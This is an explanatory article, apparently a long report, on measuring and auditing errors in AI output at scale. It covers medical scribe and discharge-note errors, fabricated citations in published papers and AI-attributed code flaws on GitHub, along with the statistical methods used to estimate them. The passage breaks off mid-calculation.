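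These judges had to answer briefly and without reasoning first, which is how companies often use them to save money. A model from Google's Gemini family that was allowed some reasoning caught about 20% of the omissions, with at most 4% false alarms, using one of the original prompts. Newer models with more time may do better still.

People also miss many omissions, but perhaps no more often than they miss other errors. The companion paper cites an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted patient messages that contained planted errors. They caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors.

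### Doctors who sign AI drafts

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial posted on the preprint site medRxiv in October 2026. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department to receive either conventional discharge papers or papers drafted by an AI model and edited by a doctor. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them in the AI group.

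| Type of error in the AI drafts | Number | Caught by doctors | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 | 82% |
| Abbreviation expanded into the wrong words | 22 | 6 | 27% |

The numbers are small, but the difference is probably real, since the 95% intervals (roughly 61% to 93% and 13% to 48%) don't overlap. A doctor who has just seen the child is likely to notice an invented claim, but a wrongly expanded abbreviation still reads like ordinary medical language. Reviewers rated none of the discrepancies in the 117 final records as seriously consequential.

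The doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians often change names, doses and details of tests. Edits alone don't show how carefully doctors checked, because a log of edits contains only the errors that someone noticed. If doctors start making fewer edits, the drafts may have improved or the doctors may have stopped reading closely.

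Checking an AI draft doesn't necessarily take much less time than writing the document yourself. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* describes a small trial at Kyoto University Hospital in which doctors who edited AI drafts finished discharge summaries about a minute sooner than doctors who wrote their own. That difference could easily be due to chance. For referrals, the doctors who edited AI drafts took longer than those who wrote their own.

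### Ontario's approved scribes

Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's purchasing agency, tested AI scribes before approving them for doctors to buy. It gave every bidder the same two simulated consultations and had medical professionals assess the notes. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), the scribes from all 20 approved vendors made errors. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Nine recorded things nobody had mentioned, including referrals and blood tests, and 17 left out key details about a patient's mental health in at least one of the tests.

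Two recordings are far too few to estimate any product's error rate. The agency's evaluators did catch serious errors, but this barely affected the outcome. Accuracy counted for 4% of a bidder's score, compared with 30% for having a presence in Ontario. Accuracy had no minimum score, so a vendor could get zero for it and still win approval. Doctors who use scribes wrote in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* that the agency's reliance on unverified information from vendors was a bigger problem than the hallucinations.

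Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible, stressed that the errors had occurred in testing and not in real appointments (Canadian HR Reporter, *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*). In *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (Glauser, 2026), physicians added that the models have improved since the tests in 2024 and that doctors have to review every note anyway. The first point is fair, although Fox and colleagues still found plenty of errors in notes from the summer of 2026. The second is weaker than it sounds, because the discharge trial suggests that reviewing doctors catch some kinds of error much better than others.

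About 5,000 Ontario physicians use AI scribes, according to the news site The Slop. If each files ten notes per working day, they add 50,000 notes a day to the backlog. Nobody appears to have announced a re-check of the notes already on file. The auditor general examined how Supply Ontario chose the vendors, not patients' records, and recommended giving accuracy more weight in future procurements.

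A re-check would be difficult. Clinics may also buy scribes that are not on the approved list, so a checker could not rely on the list to find every scribe in use. Repeating what Fox and colleagues did would require the recording or transcript of each consultation, and a clinic may have kept only the note. Wrong drugs would be the easiest errors to check first, since a program could compare the note with the prescription. An omitted remark about a patient's mental health may be impossible to recover unless the doctor or patient remembers it.

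### Tools that check references

Invented references should be easier to catch, because a checker can look each one up. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (July 2026) compared five tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found problems in 33, ranging from a wrong title or web identifier to a work that nobody could find.

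| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 97% | 49% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 94% | 52% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 88% | 61% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 73% | 25% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 55% | 72% |

RefChecker missed only one problem but flagged half of the sound references. HalRef flagged sound references slightly more often than problematic ones, so its flags were useless on this test. It may have done poorly partly because its developer built it for papers in one conference's format. The false alarms had ordinary causes, such as a tool misreading a reference in a PDF or searching a database that didn't include the work.

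Nearly a third of the references in the test had problems, which makes the tools' precision higher than it would be where errors are rarer. If only 1% had problems, which would still be high for most collections of published papers, RefChecker would flag about 510 of every 1,000 references to catch ten bad ones, and a person would have to look up every flagged reference. The comparison is also small, and 26 of the 33 problems came from a single document.

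### Errors that survive an expert revision

People can also miss errors when they set out to correct a whole collection. Zhou and colleagues checked whether the 68 wrong answers in their sample of 200 database-query entries were still present in a corrected version of the benchmark. Its maintainers had released that version in November 2025, after a year of user feedback and a review by five PhD students and a number of engineers. Forty-seven of the 68 errors remained.

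The errors in this study were in the benchmark's own answer key, not in AI output. The study is still useful because it is a rare measurement of what a real correction effort left uncorrected. On these figures, the maintainers fixed about three errors in ten. Some of the rest may be disagreements about what counts as an error, since other researchers' published error rates for all or part of the same benchmark range from about 7% to 53%.

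Faulty answer keys also make it harder to test checkers. In the companion paper, Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes, which researchers often use as model answers, with the transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the two collections averaged about 11 and 7 per note. The standard was strict, because a good note can leave out some of what a patient said. But a checker that correctly pointed out a mistake in one of these notes could lose marks for a false alarm.

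### Using laboratory results on a real backlog

An experiment's sensitivity figure is an average over the kinds of error it included. In the discharge trial, doctors caught 24 of the 44 errors, or 55%. Of the 20 errors left in the signed papers, 16 were wrongly expanded abbreviations. If similar doctors read the papers again and caught each kind of error at the same rate as before, they would catch only about 38% of the remaining errors, or roughly eight.

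The same thing should happen in any backlog that people have already reviewed. The remaining errors are mostly the kinds that people overlook, so similar people reading it again will find a smaller share of the errors than the first reviewers did. A different kind of checker, such as a program that compares every abbreviation with an approved list, would make more sense.

Settings that work in the laboratory may also need changing. When Fox and colleagues tried their omission detectors on 261 of the commercial scribes' notes, none of the cut-off scores they had chosen on the test notes still worked. They had to set new ones using notes in which the audit had found no errors. Human checkers could easily be more alert in an experiment where every third item contains an error than when reading letters of which 97% are fine.

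Experiments are more reliable for choosing between checkers than for predicting how many errors one will find. A judge that can't distinguish damaged notes from intact ones in a controlled test is unlikely to do so in a messy archive, so the auditor can rule it out with little effort. She can also learn which kinds of error a checker tends to miss and search for those separately.

She shouldn't use the laboratory figure to estimate how many errors remain. Suppose her checker caught 80% of the errors in a test but catches only 50% in the backlog. If it finds 3,000 wrong letters, she will conclude that 750 are left when there are 3,000. An elusion test on 2,400 of the letters it passed would reveal the mistake, because she would expect about nine errors and find about 38.

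## Large audits of published papers for invented references

Invented references are among the few AI errors that a program can look for in millions of documents, because the program needs only each reference's title and a good catalogue. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) call citations "a more auditable surface" than technical claims, which often take an expert to assess.

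Checking whether a reference is real depends more on the database than on the AI model. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models 100 references each, half of them invalid, and asked which were valid. With web search, the models were right 38% of the time on average, which is worse than guessing. The large audits use AI models to clean up references and remove false alarms, but rely on databases to establish whether a work exists.

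A failed lookup doesn't prove that an AI model invented the reference. Databases have gaps, and people were citing papers that don't exist long before chatbots. *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019) counted 19 journal articles from 2018 and 2019 that cited the same non-existent paper. Two audits from 2026 deal with this problem in quite different ways.

### Checking references by their PubMed number

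In *Fabricated citations*, a letter in The Lancet, Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) looked for individual fake references. They scanned the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, from January 2023 to 18 February 2026. The scan covered 2,471,758 papers with 125.6 million references.

1. They kept the 97.1 million references that carried a PubMed identifier, or PMID, the number that the PubMed index assigns to each paper.
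2. A program looked up each number and compared the paper it belonged to with the paper that the reference described.
3. Where the two didn't match, simple rules removed garbled text. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small AI model, then removed references that were only careless, such as a real title in shortened form.
4. The program searched for the rest in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. If it found the work, it recorded a wrong identifier. If it found nothing, it classed the reference as fabricated.

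This left 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. The share rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

Three reviewers checked 500 entries without seeing the system's verdicts and put its precision at 91%. About 360 of the 4,046 entries it flagged may therefore be false alarms. The test could not measure recall, so the letter gives no estimate of how many fakes the system missed.

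The larger problem is that the audit covered only references with a PMID. Topaz and colleagues left out the other 23%, some 28.5 million, which they describe as mostly websites, books and other material that PubMed doesn't index. But an invented paper has no PMID of its own, so the audit could include a fake reference only if it carried another paper's PMID.

That can happen in at least two ways. *谁的锅？* ("Whose fault is it?"; 李 and 梅, 2026) describes a commentary that PNAS retracted in July 2026. The commentary's authors had asked Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PMIDs into formatted references and didn't check the result, and most of the dozen or so references were untraceable. Such an error can leave a real PMID attached to an invented title. A reader's comment under Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) suggests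 the second way. Few journals ask authors for PMIDs, the reader wrote, so software at the publisher or the archive probably added many of them by loose matching. If so, a fake reference would get a PMID only if it resembled a real paper.

Either way, invented references are probably much more common among the 23% than among the references that Topaz and colleagues checked. The same reader gave an example from outside PubMed Central, a materials science paper with at least nine invented references. Their listed authors included "J. Doe" and "J. Smith", and their web identifiers led nowhere. One paper can't show how common such cases are, but the method in the Lancet letter would have skipped all nine.

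### Counting the excess over a baseline

Zhao and colleagues counted only the rise in unmatched references since AI came into use. They searched for each title in a local index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large catalogues of research, and matched 95.1%. They then used a language model to set aside entries that weren't academic works, which cut the unmatched share to 2.33%. Cleaning up misread titles cut it to 1.54%. They looked up the rest in Google Scholar and accepted a reference if the site had a clear record of the work or showed several papers citing the same title.

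The share that still had no match held roughly steady until late 2022 and then climbed. The estimate is

excess = (unmatched share now − unmatched share before AI) × number of references

Suppose that 1.0% of references failed to match in 2021 and 1.3% in 2025. Out of a million references from 2025, 13,000 would fail, but 10,000 of those would be expected at the 2021 rate. The other 3,000 are the estimated number of invented references. Zhao and colleagues use a regression to make this comparison month by month.

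This is close to the first half of the Rogan–Gladen correction, using the old unmatched share as the false-alarm rate. Zhao and colleagues skip the second half, which would scale the result up to account for fakes that the search wrongly matched to something. This omission is one reason to think their figures are too low, and they think so too.

The method's one weak point is its assumption that real references are as easy to match now as they were in 2021. With 111 million references, the sampling error is tiny, but a small drift in that baseline would matter. For PubMed Central, the estimated excess in August 2025 was 0.27% of references, so a drift of 0.1 percentage points would account for more than a third of it. Drift might occur if authors began citing more work that was too new for the catalogues. The Google Scholar step partly guards against this, and Zhao and colleagues report that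 their sensitivity tests gave very similar results. In arXiv papers, the excess is also larger where the writing shows more signs of AI use, as one would expect if AI caused it.

The 2025 total of 146,932 includes a projection, because the data stop in August and Zhao and colleagues assumed the trend continued to December.

### Two answers for the same archive

Both teams studied PubMed Central, but their results differ widely. Zhao and colleagues put the number of invented references there at 8,140 for August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years.

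Comparing rates is fairer than comparing totals. Papers in both audits have about 51 references on average, so it is possible to express both results per 10,000 papers:

| | Topaz and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers examined | 2.47 million | 374,807 (a random 10%) |
| References left out | the 23% without a PMID | those that aren't academic works |
| Period compared | October to December 2025 | August 2025 |
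| Invented references per 10,000 papers | 51 | about 1,390 |
| Names the individual references | yes | no |

The second estimate is about 27 times the first, even though the first covers a slightly later period, when the problem had probably grown.

The excluded references could explain the whole gap. Every 10,000 papers contain about 115,000 references without a PMID. If the missing 1,340 or so invented references are all among them, 1.2% of those references are invented, compared with 0.013% of the ones with a PMID. An invented paper normally has no PMID, so a very lopsided split, here about 90 to 1, is to be expected. Some of the gap probably has other causes. The filters in the Lancet audit must have discarded some invented references, and the baseline in the other audit may have drifted.

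An elusion test would help settle the matter. Someone would draw 1,000 references at random from the excluded 28.5 million and look each one up by hand. The sample should come from late 2025, the period the 1.2% applies to. If the exclusion explains the whole gap, about 12 of the 1,000 would be invented. Nobody appears to have done this, although it would take a few people only a few weeks.

A third estimate supports the higher figure. For *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a Nature feature (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), the company Grounded AI sampled just over 4,000 publications from 2025, some of them from Europe PMC, a sister archive. Its software ranked them by how suspicious their references looked, and Nature's reporters checked the top 100 by hand. They found 65 publications with at least one reference to a work that didn't seem to exist. That is 1.6% of the sample even if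 none of the other 3,900 publications had such a reference, and the software had marked a few hundred of those as carrying some risk.

| Source | Papers from 2025 with an invented reference |
|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | 0.22% |
| Naddaf and Quill | at least 1.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues | about 2 percentage points or more above the baseline |

The last row shows the smallest rise in any of the four collections that Zhao and colleagues studied, and it covers their whole observation window. The comparison is rough because the sample for Nature came from all subjects and only five large publishers. Still, a true rate of 0.22% would be hard to reconcile with 65 confirmed cases in 4,000.

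The number in the Lancet letter is therefore best read as a minimum. The excess over the baseline is a better starting point for estimating how many invented references are in the biomedical literature, but publishers can use only the Lancet list to correct papers.

### Audits of conference papers

Several smaller audits cover computer science conferences, where papers are public and authors adopted AI early. These audits differ a lot in their denominators and review standards.

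Xu and colleagues ran 2.2 million references from eight AI and security conferences through their program and checked everything it flagged. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, did the same for three conferences on language technology. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* reports that the detection company GPTZero scanned most of the papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and confirmed 100 invented references in 51 of them. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) notes that three to five expert reviewers had read each of those 51 papers.

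| Audit | Papers | What counts | Share of 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 56,381 (2020–2025) | untraceable work, or a real one under a badly wrong title | 1.61% |
| Sakai and colleagues | 17,842 (2024–2025) | no such work, or at least two details wrong | 2.59% |
| GPTZero | 4,841 of 5,290 at NeurIPS 2025 | confirmed invention | 1.05% |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security, 2025 | at least two works that don't exist or have substantially wrong authors | about 5% |

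GPTZero and Russinovich and colleagues both checked NeurIPS 2025 papers, but one rate is about five times the other. The higher rate, 5%, requires two bad references per paper, which should have made it lower. However, it counts "likely" inventions, and its standard includes real works cited with the wrong authors. It also relies on RefChecker, which flagged half of the sound references in a small comparison by Badalova and Mayr. The 5% may be right, but a hand-checked sample of the flagged references would make it much easier to believe.

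Sakai and colleagues found 20 papers with invented references from 2024 and 275 from 2025, but these are probably undercounts. They extracted 741,656 references but tested only those that mentioned arXiv or one of the field's own conferences, so they would have missed invented journal articles.

GhostCite shows why these audits need a baseline. Between 2020 and 2024, an average of 0.89% of papers had an invalid reference, and the rate before ChatGPT was much the same as in 2023 and 2024. More than half of the 1.61% in 2025 may therefore have nothing to do with AI. Sixteen papers give the same wrong title for a real paper on image recognition, an error Xu and colleagues traced to the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers.

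Publishers' records can also be wrong. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, checked 828 references from computing education papers whose authors didn't seem to match the publisher's records. In 229 of them, the reference was correct in the PDF and the publisher's data was wrong. Auditors who work from a database instead of the papers can therefore blame authors for mistakes they didn't make.

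### What an audit costs

The software is cheap to run. Russinovich and colleagues report a cost of about four cents per paper for scanning one conference. At that price, scanning all 2.47 million papers in the Lancet audit would cost about $100,000, and scanning the roughly 7 million scholarly publications from 2025 would cost about $280,000.

Confirming the flags is the expensive part. Xu and colleagues needed 16 people and about a month to check 2,530 flagged references, or roughly an hour per reference if they worked full time. Only 739 were invalid, a precision of 29%. Another 1,301 were real works that took a long search to find, and 490 were websites and other non-academic sources. At $20 an hour, this checking would add about 90 cents per paper audited, more than twenty times the cost of the scan.

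Ranking papers by their number of doubtful references helps editors decide which to check first. Sakai and colleagues found an invented reference in 5% of papers with one doubtful reference and 77% of those with four or more. They checked 2,950 papers by hand, and the 168 with at least three doubtful references included 96 of the 295 affected papers. An editor with little time could start with those 168 and find a third of the affected papers for about a seventeenth of the work. The other two-thirds have only one or two doubtful references and look much like thousands of papers with nothing wrong.

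### How invented references get into journals

Zhao and colleagues also followed the errors through two stages of screening. The first was moderation at arXiv, where volunteers and software decide which manuscripts to post. The researchers compared posted papers with 30,981 rejected ones. By August 2025, the rate of invented references was 4.5 times as high in rejected manuscripts as in posted ones, but because arXiv accepted many more papers than it rejected, an estimated 78.8% of the invented references were still posted. This is weak evidence of how well moderators can spot fake references, since arXiv doesn't ask them to audit reference lists. They seem to reject some of these papers for other flaws.

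The second stage was peer review. Zhao and colleagues found the journal versions of 2,241 preprints that had unmatched references. The preprints came from bioRxiv, a biology repository, and 85.3% of their invented references remained in the journal versions. The percentages for the two stages describe different repositories, so multiplying them would not give the share of invented references that get through both.

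The 85.3% also excludes any preprint that no journal accepted. Editors may be stopping many invented references by rejecting whole manuscripts, and some evidence suggests they do. Grounded AI's chief executive told Naddaf and Quill that his software flags about ten times as many problem references in submissions as in published work. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political economy journal, said she had rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in one month over fake references. Journals thus seem better at rejecting papers with invented references than at removing such references from the papers they accept.

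Invented references that remain in published papers make later audits harder. Google Scholar may create an entry for a nonexistent work once a published paper cites it, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries. Their method treats a title as real if several papers cite it, so it will eventually miss a fake that enough authors copy.

### What publishers have done

When Topaz and colleagues finished their audit in February 2026, 98.4% of the 2,810 papers on the list remained uncorrected, Topaz told ThePrint. Publishers had acted on about 45. Nobody seems to have published a newer count, so it isn't known how many more papers have been corrected or retracted since.

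Some delay is normal. Figures from PubPeer, a site where readers comment on published papers, show a median of ten months between the first comment on a paper and its retraction, as Retraction Watch's *Publisher to issue corrections to papers with fake references* reports. Individual cases vary widely:

| Paper | What happened |
|---|---|
| International Dental Journal | corrected in March 2026, two months after the scholar it miscited reported it |
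| Journal of Further and Higher Education | retracted about six months after publication, when its own editors couldn't explain the fake references in their editorial |
| PNAS commentary | retracted after nine months |
| DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences | unchanged after a year |

The second case comes from Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal's editors for fake references* (2026), and the last from its *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn't updated article with fake reference* (2026). The invented reference in the last case credits a co-founder of Retraction Watch with a Nature article he never wrote, so the publisher almost certainly noticed the complaint.

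Editors disagree about how to handle papers with invented references. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of leading medical journals, argued in The Lancet that a paper with an invented reference should be retracted. Topaz prefers a correction when one or two invented references are incidental to the findings, and Retraction Watch reports that 91% of the papers on his list have no more than two. He would retract a paper such as the one in which 18 of 30 references appear to be fake.

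The list isn't accurate enough to justify retracting every paper on it. Its precision is 91%, so publishers would probably retract a couple of hundred papers that have no invented references. Checking all 4,046 papers by hand first would take one person about two years at the GhostCite team's pace, which is a small job when divided among the publishers.

Review articles should be checked first. Topaz and colleagues found that the rate of fabricated references was 57% higher in reviews than in other papers, and doctors use reviews to decide on treatment. In a review, the cited studies are the evidence. Mohammad Hosseini and David Resnik, who study research ethics, argue that inventing them can amount to fabricating data.

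Conference organisers have acted faster, mostly before publication, when they can still reject the paper. For ICLR 2026, another AI conference, GPTZero screened more than 700,000 references and flagged 9,000, and the organisers rejected every submission in which they confirmed an invented reference. The organisers of ACL 2026, a language technology conference, removed over 100 papers they had already accepted. The NeurIPS papers were already public when GPTZero reported on them. *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) quotes the board's statement, which left it unclear what would happen to those papers.

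Hardly anyone notifies the people affected. One exception is the editor of Disability Studies Quarterly, who wrote to scholars whose names had been used in a hallucinated citation. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) treats this as unusual, and one recipient was surprised to hear from an editor. Readers who relied on the false citation are harder to reach, because a journal seldom knows who they are.

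### References that exist but don't support the claim

The main objection to all these audits is that they check only whether a reference exists, which is the easiest thing to test. A real paper may not support the claim it is cited for, or may even contradict it. Hosseini called the Lancet audit "low-hanging fruit" and thinks that inaccurate or biased citations of real work are the bigger problem. Zhao and colleagues largely agree, writing that real citations attached to claims they don't support are more common and harder to detect.

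Nobody has done a comparably large count of real papers cited for claims they don't support, because a checker would have to read both the citing and the cited paper and understand the claim. There is reason to expect many, since 13 of 75 researchers who use AI told a survey by Xu and colleagues that they cite papers it suggests without reading them. Authors also misused references before AI, so an audit would need its own pre-AI baseline.

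The audits are still useful, though the objection limits what they can show. An invented reference is strong evidence that nobody looked up that source, and the author may not have looked up the others either. Zhao and colleagues found that the valid references in such papers skew towards prolific and highly cited authors, as the invented ones do, which suggests that AI chose some of the valid references too. Editors could therefore use a four-cent scan to decide which papers an expert should check.

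The auditor with 200,000 letters could borrow this method and have a program quickly check whether every rule and form number in them exists. The program could not check whether a rule applies to the person who received the letter, and most of the harmful errors are likely to be rules that don't apply.

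## Large audits of AI-written code already in use

Code is easier to audit in bulk than scientific prose. Most projects keep their code in a *repository*, an archive of past and current versions, and automatic tools can search it for many kinds of fault. Identifying which code AI wrote is harder.

### Tracing code back to an AI tool

Most programmers use Git, a program that saves each set of changes as a *commit* with a date, an author's name and email, and a message. Some AI coding tools leave traces in these fields. They may commit under their own account or add a line to the message naming the tool as co-author.

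Audits still miss a lot of AI-written code, because a programmer can paste in a chatbot's code and commit it under her own name, or delete the co-author line. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) points out that Git fields are self-declared and that a tool's name can match a real person's. Some auditors look instead for instruction files that programmers write for AI agents, but these files only show that a project was ready to use an agent.

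*Between the Commits* (2026) examined 205 repositories from a collection of logged AI coding sessions and found that 117 had no commits attributed to AI. Either no one kept any code from those sessions, or people committed it under their own names.

Toolmakers could label code when their tools generate it, using a watermark or a digital signature. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Code in the Wild* why this would do little to help audit code already in use. Labeling needs the toolmaker's cooperation, it can't cover code that already exists, and the label is hard to trace once someone copies a fragment elsewhere.

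### An audit of 302,600 AI-labelled commits

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) carried out the largest audit of code labelled as AI-written, *Debt Behind the AI Boom*. They searched public activity on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, from January 2024 to March 2026. They kept repositories with at least 100 stars that contained Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. This left 302,579 commits in 6,299 repositories, each commit carrying the marks of one of five AI tools. In a random sample of 100 commits, 99 were labelled correctly and the other had disappeared from GitHub.

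For each commit, the researchers ran the same checking programs on the affected files as they stood before and after the change. They counted a problem as introduced only if it was absent before, present afterwards, and on a line that the commit changed. This keeps old problems in the same file from counting against the AI.

| Type of issue | Issues introduced | Share of issues | Commits affected | Share of commits |
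|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style and maintainability | 432,748 | 89.3% | 25,740 | 8.5% |
| Correctness | 28,931 | 6.0% | 1,650 | 0.5% |
| Security | 22,687 | 4.7% | 5,142 | 1.7% |
| All | 484,366 | 100% | 27,677 | 9.1% |

The 484,366 issues came from 9% of the commits, which added an average of 17.5 each. The other 91% added no detectable issue. Most of the issues are what programmers call *code smells*, such as an unused variable or an instruction to ignore every error without recording it. Code smells make a program harder to maintain but may never cause a failure.

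About four-fifths of the correctness issues were references to something the code never defined. One missing definition can produce an issue on every line that depends on it, so the count of 28,931 probably overstates the number of separate mistakes.

AI commits also fixed 439,817 existing code smells, slightly more than they introduced. But they introduced more correctness and security problems than they fixed. For security, they introduced about 1.5 times as many as they fixed.

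### What the checking programs can't see

Liu and colleagues used *static analysers*, programs that check code against a list of rules without running it. A static analyser can detect an undefined name or a risky way of handling untrusted input, but it can't check whether the code does what it is meant to do. Code that calculates a benefit from last year's rates can pass without an alert, and so can code that solves the wrong problem. Static analysers also can't detect poor overall design or inadequate tests.

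The tools also raise false alarms. Two of the researchers checked 99 of the reported issues and accepted 85.9% as real. At that rate, about 68,000 of the 484,366 reported issues would be false alarms. The researchers also report a recall of 100%, but this means little because they sampled only flagged issues and so could not have found any that the tools missed.

The unit of counting also matters. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025) found identifiable vulnerabilities in about 12% of AI-attributed files on GitHub. That is seven times the share of commits with a security issue in the larger audit, but a file may contain changes from many commits. The two audits also used different analysers.

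Neither figure shows that AI writes worse code than people do. Liu and colleagues did not compare AI commits with human ones, because an unlabelled commit may contain AI code and a labelled one may contain human edits. *Between the Commits* lists several studies that do make the comparison, but those studies also have trouble telling AI code from human code. Commits from before late 2022 would be a cleaner baseline, similar to the one Zhao and colleagues used for references, although programmers and projects have changed since then.

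### Issues that disappear

The researchers then looked for 464,900 of the issues in the latest version of each repository. They found 105,364 of them, or 22.7%.

| Time since the AI commit | Issues tracked | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

The older groups don't have fewer issues left than the newer ones, which suggests that programmers aren't steadily clearing the existing issues and that an issue either disappears early or stays in the code. The comparison is rough because the groups contain different projects.

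An issue counts as resolved if a programmer deletes or rewrites the file for some other reason, even if nobody noticed the issue. Code changes constantly, so a good part of the 77% may have been resolved this way. Some fixes were clearly deliberate. In Intel's librealsense, software for depth cameras, GitHub Copilot replaced a number with a named constant but never defined the constant. A maintainer added the definition about three weeks later.

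Liu and colleagues think the 22.7% survival rate is slightly too low, but it could easily be too high. Their accuracy figures imply that the method classed 45 of the 99 hand-checked issues as still present, twice the share in the full data, so the hand-checked issues weren't typical. Of the 51 that were actually gone, it wrongly classed six as present. Adjusting for the method's errors with the Rogan–Gladen correction would lower the survival rate to about 16%, but that figure is also rough because it depends on only those 51 cases.

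### Guessing from style

A label-based audit misses every unlabelled commit. To include these, Wang and colleagues built a detector that tries to identify AI-written code from the code itself. They ran it on changes made to the 1,000 most-starred GitHub projects from 2022 to mid-2025. The share of files it classed as AI-written ranged from 25.4% for Java to 45.4% for TypeScript.

These figures are much less informative than they look, because the detector often mistakes human code for AI code. On a test set that was half AI code and half human code, it had a precision of 71.6% and a sensitivity of 72.2%, which means it classed about 29% of the human files as AI-written. The 25.4% figure for Java is lower than the 29% expected if people had written all the code, so correcting for the detector's errors gives an estimate below zero. The same correction gives about 39% for TypeScript.

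The human half of the test set also dates from 2008 to 2010, so the detector may make more or fewer mistakes on modern human code. For system languages such as C and Java, the supposed AI share peaked in the third quarter of 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, and then fell, which hints at a problem with the detector.

Wang and colleagues applied the detector to more than 7,000 code changes linked to published vulnerabilities and attributed over 75% of the flaws to people. The share attributed to AI, less than 25%, is again below the detector's false-alarm rate. Their comparison of flaws with fixes is a little more reliable, because false alarms should partly cancel out. In every language, AI's share of the code that introduced flaws was higher than its share of the code that fixed them, by 0.4 percentage points for Rust and 7.6 for C#.

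### Published vulnerabilities traced to AI code

Another approach starts from software flaws that security researchers have published in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* scanned 46,831 security advisories from May 2025 to 24 March 2026 and linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI-written code. It rated 43 of them high or critical.

In the method Vibe Security Radar describes, a program finds the commit that fixed a flaw, identifies the earlier commit that last changed the faulty lines, and checks it for an AI tool's signature. AI models then judge whether that earlier commit caused the flaw.

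Each step loses cases. Only 24% of the advisories came with a fix, so the 78 cases came from the roughly 11,200 advisories that could be traced. The commit that last touched a line may not be the one that caused the problem, and *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) calls this kind of automatic attribution unreliable. Missing signatures also hide cases. Hanqing Zhao, one of the Georgia Tech researchers, gave the example of OpenClaw, which seems to be largely AI-written and has more than 300 advisories, though he could confirm AI involvement in only about 20. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, he estimated that the real total was five to ten times the 74 cases confirmed at that point.

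The monthly count rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. More AI code, more labelling and more people looking for flaws would each raise the count, and we can't tell from the count alone how much each contributed.

### Re-scanning old code with new models

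An auditor can re-check all code without first working out whether a person or an AI wrote it. Several companies did this in 2026 with current AI models, mostly on *open-source* software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Much of that code was written by people before AI tools existed, but the audits show how a re-check of AI-written code would go.

The models have quickly become good at finding vulnerabilities. On CyberGym, an academic test, they found under 20% of them at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

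Anthropic publishes running totals for its own programme. On 2 November 2026 they stood as follows:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the projects | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by the projects | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed. That rate can't be applied to the other 31,590 candidates, because Anthropic gives priority to the most serious findings. The rate also includes real bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that a project may never fix. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went out without the outside review.

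VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much harsher. VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, counted about 1,650 duplicates and 419 withdrawals in Anthropic's public ledger, against 217 fixes. The dashboard's figure of 629 fixes is higher because the dashboard and the ledger count differently. The growth in duplicates, from two in September to 1,670 in November, is the more useful warning. VulnCheck argues that the longer a finding waits for review, the more likely someone else will report it first.

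A single scan misses many potential issues, even with a strong model. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the security company Echo gave three leading models the same three projects and instructions. After Echo removed repeats and false positives, 121 potential issues remained. Of these, one was found by all three models, 20 by two models, and each of the other 100 by only one.

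So small an overlap implies that many more remain. Anne Chao's version of capture–recapture, which works with several checkers, adds at least

(2/3) × 100² ÷ (2 × 20) ≈ 167

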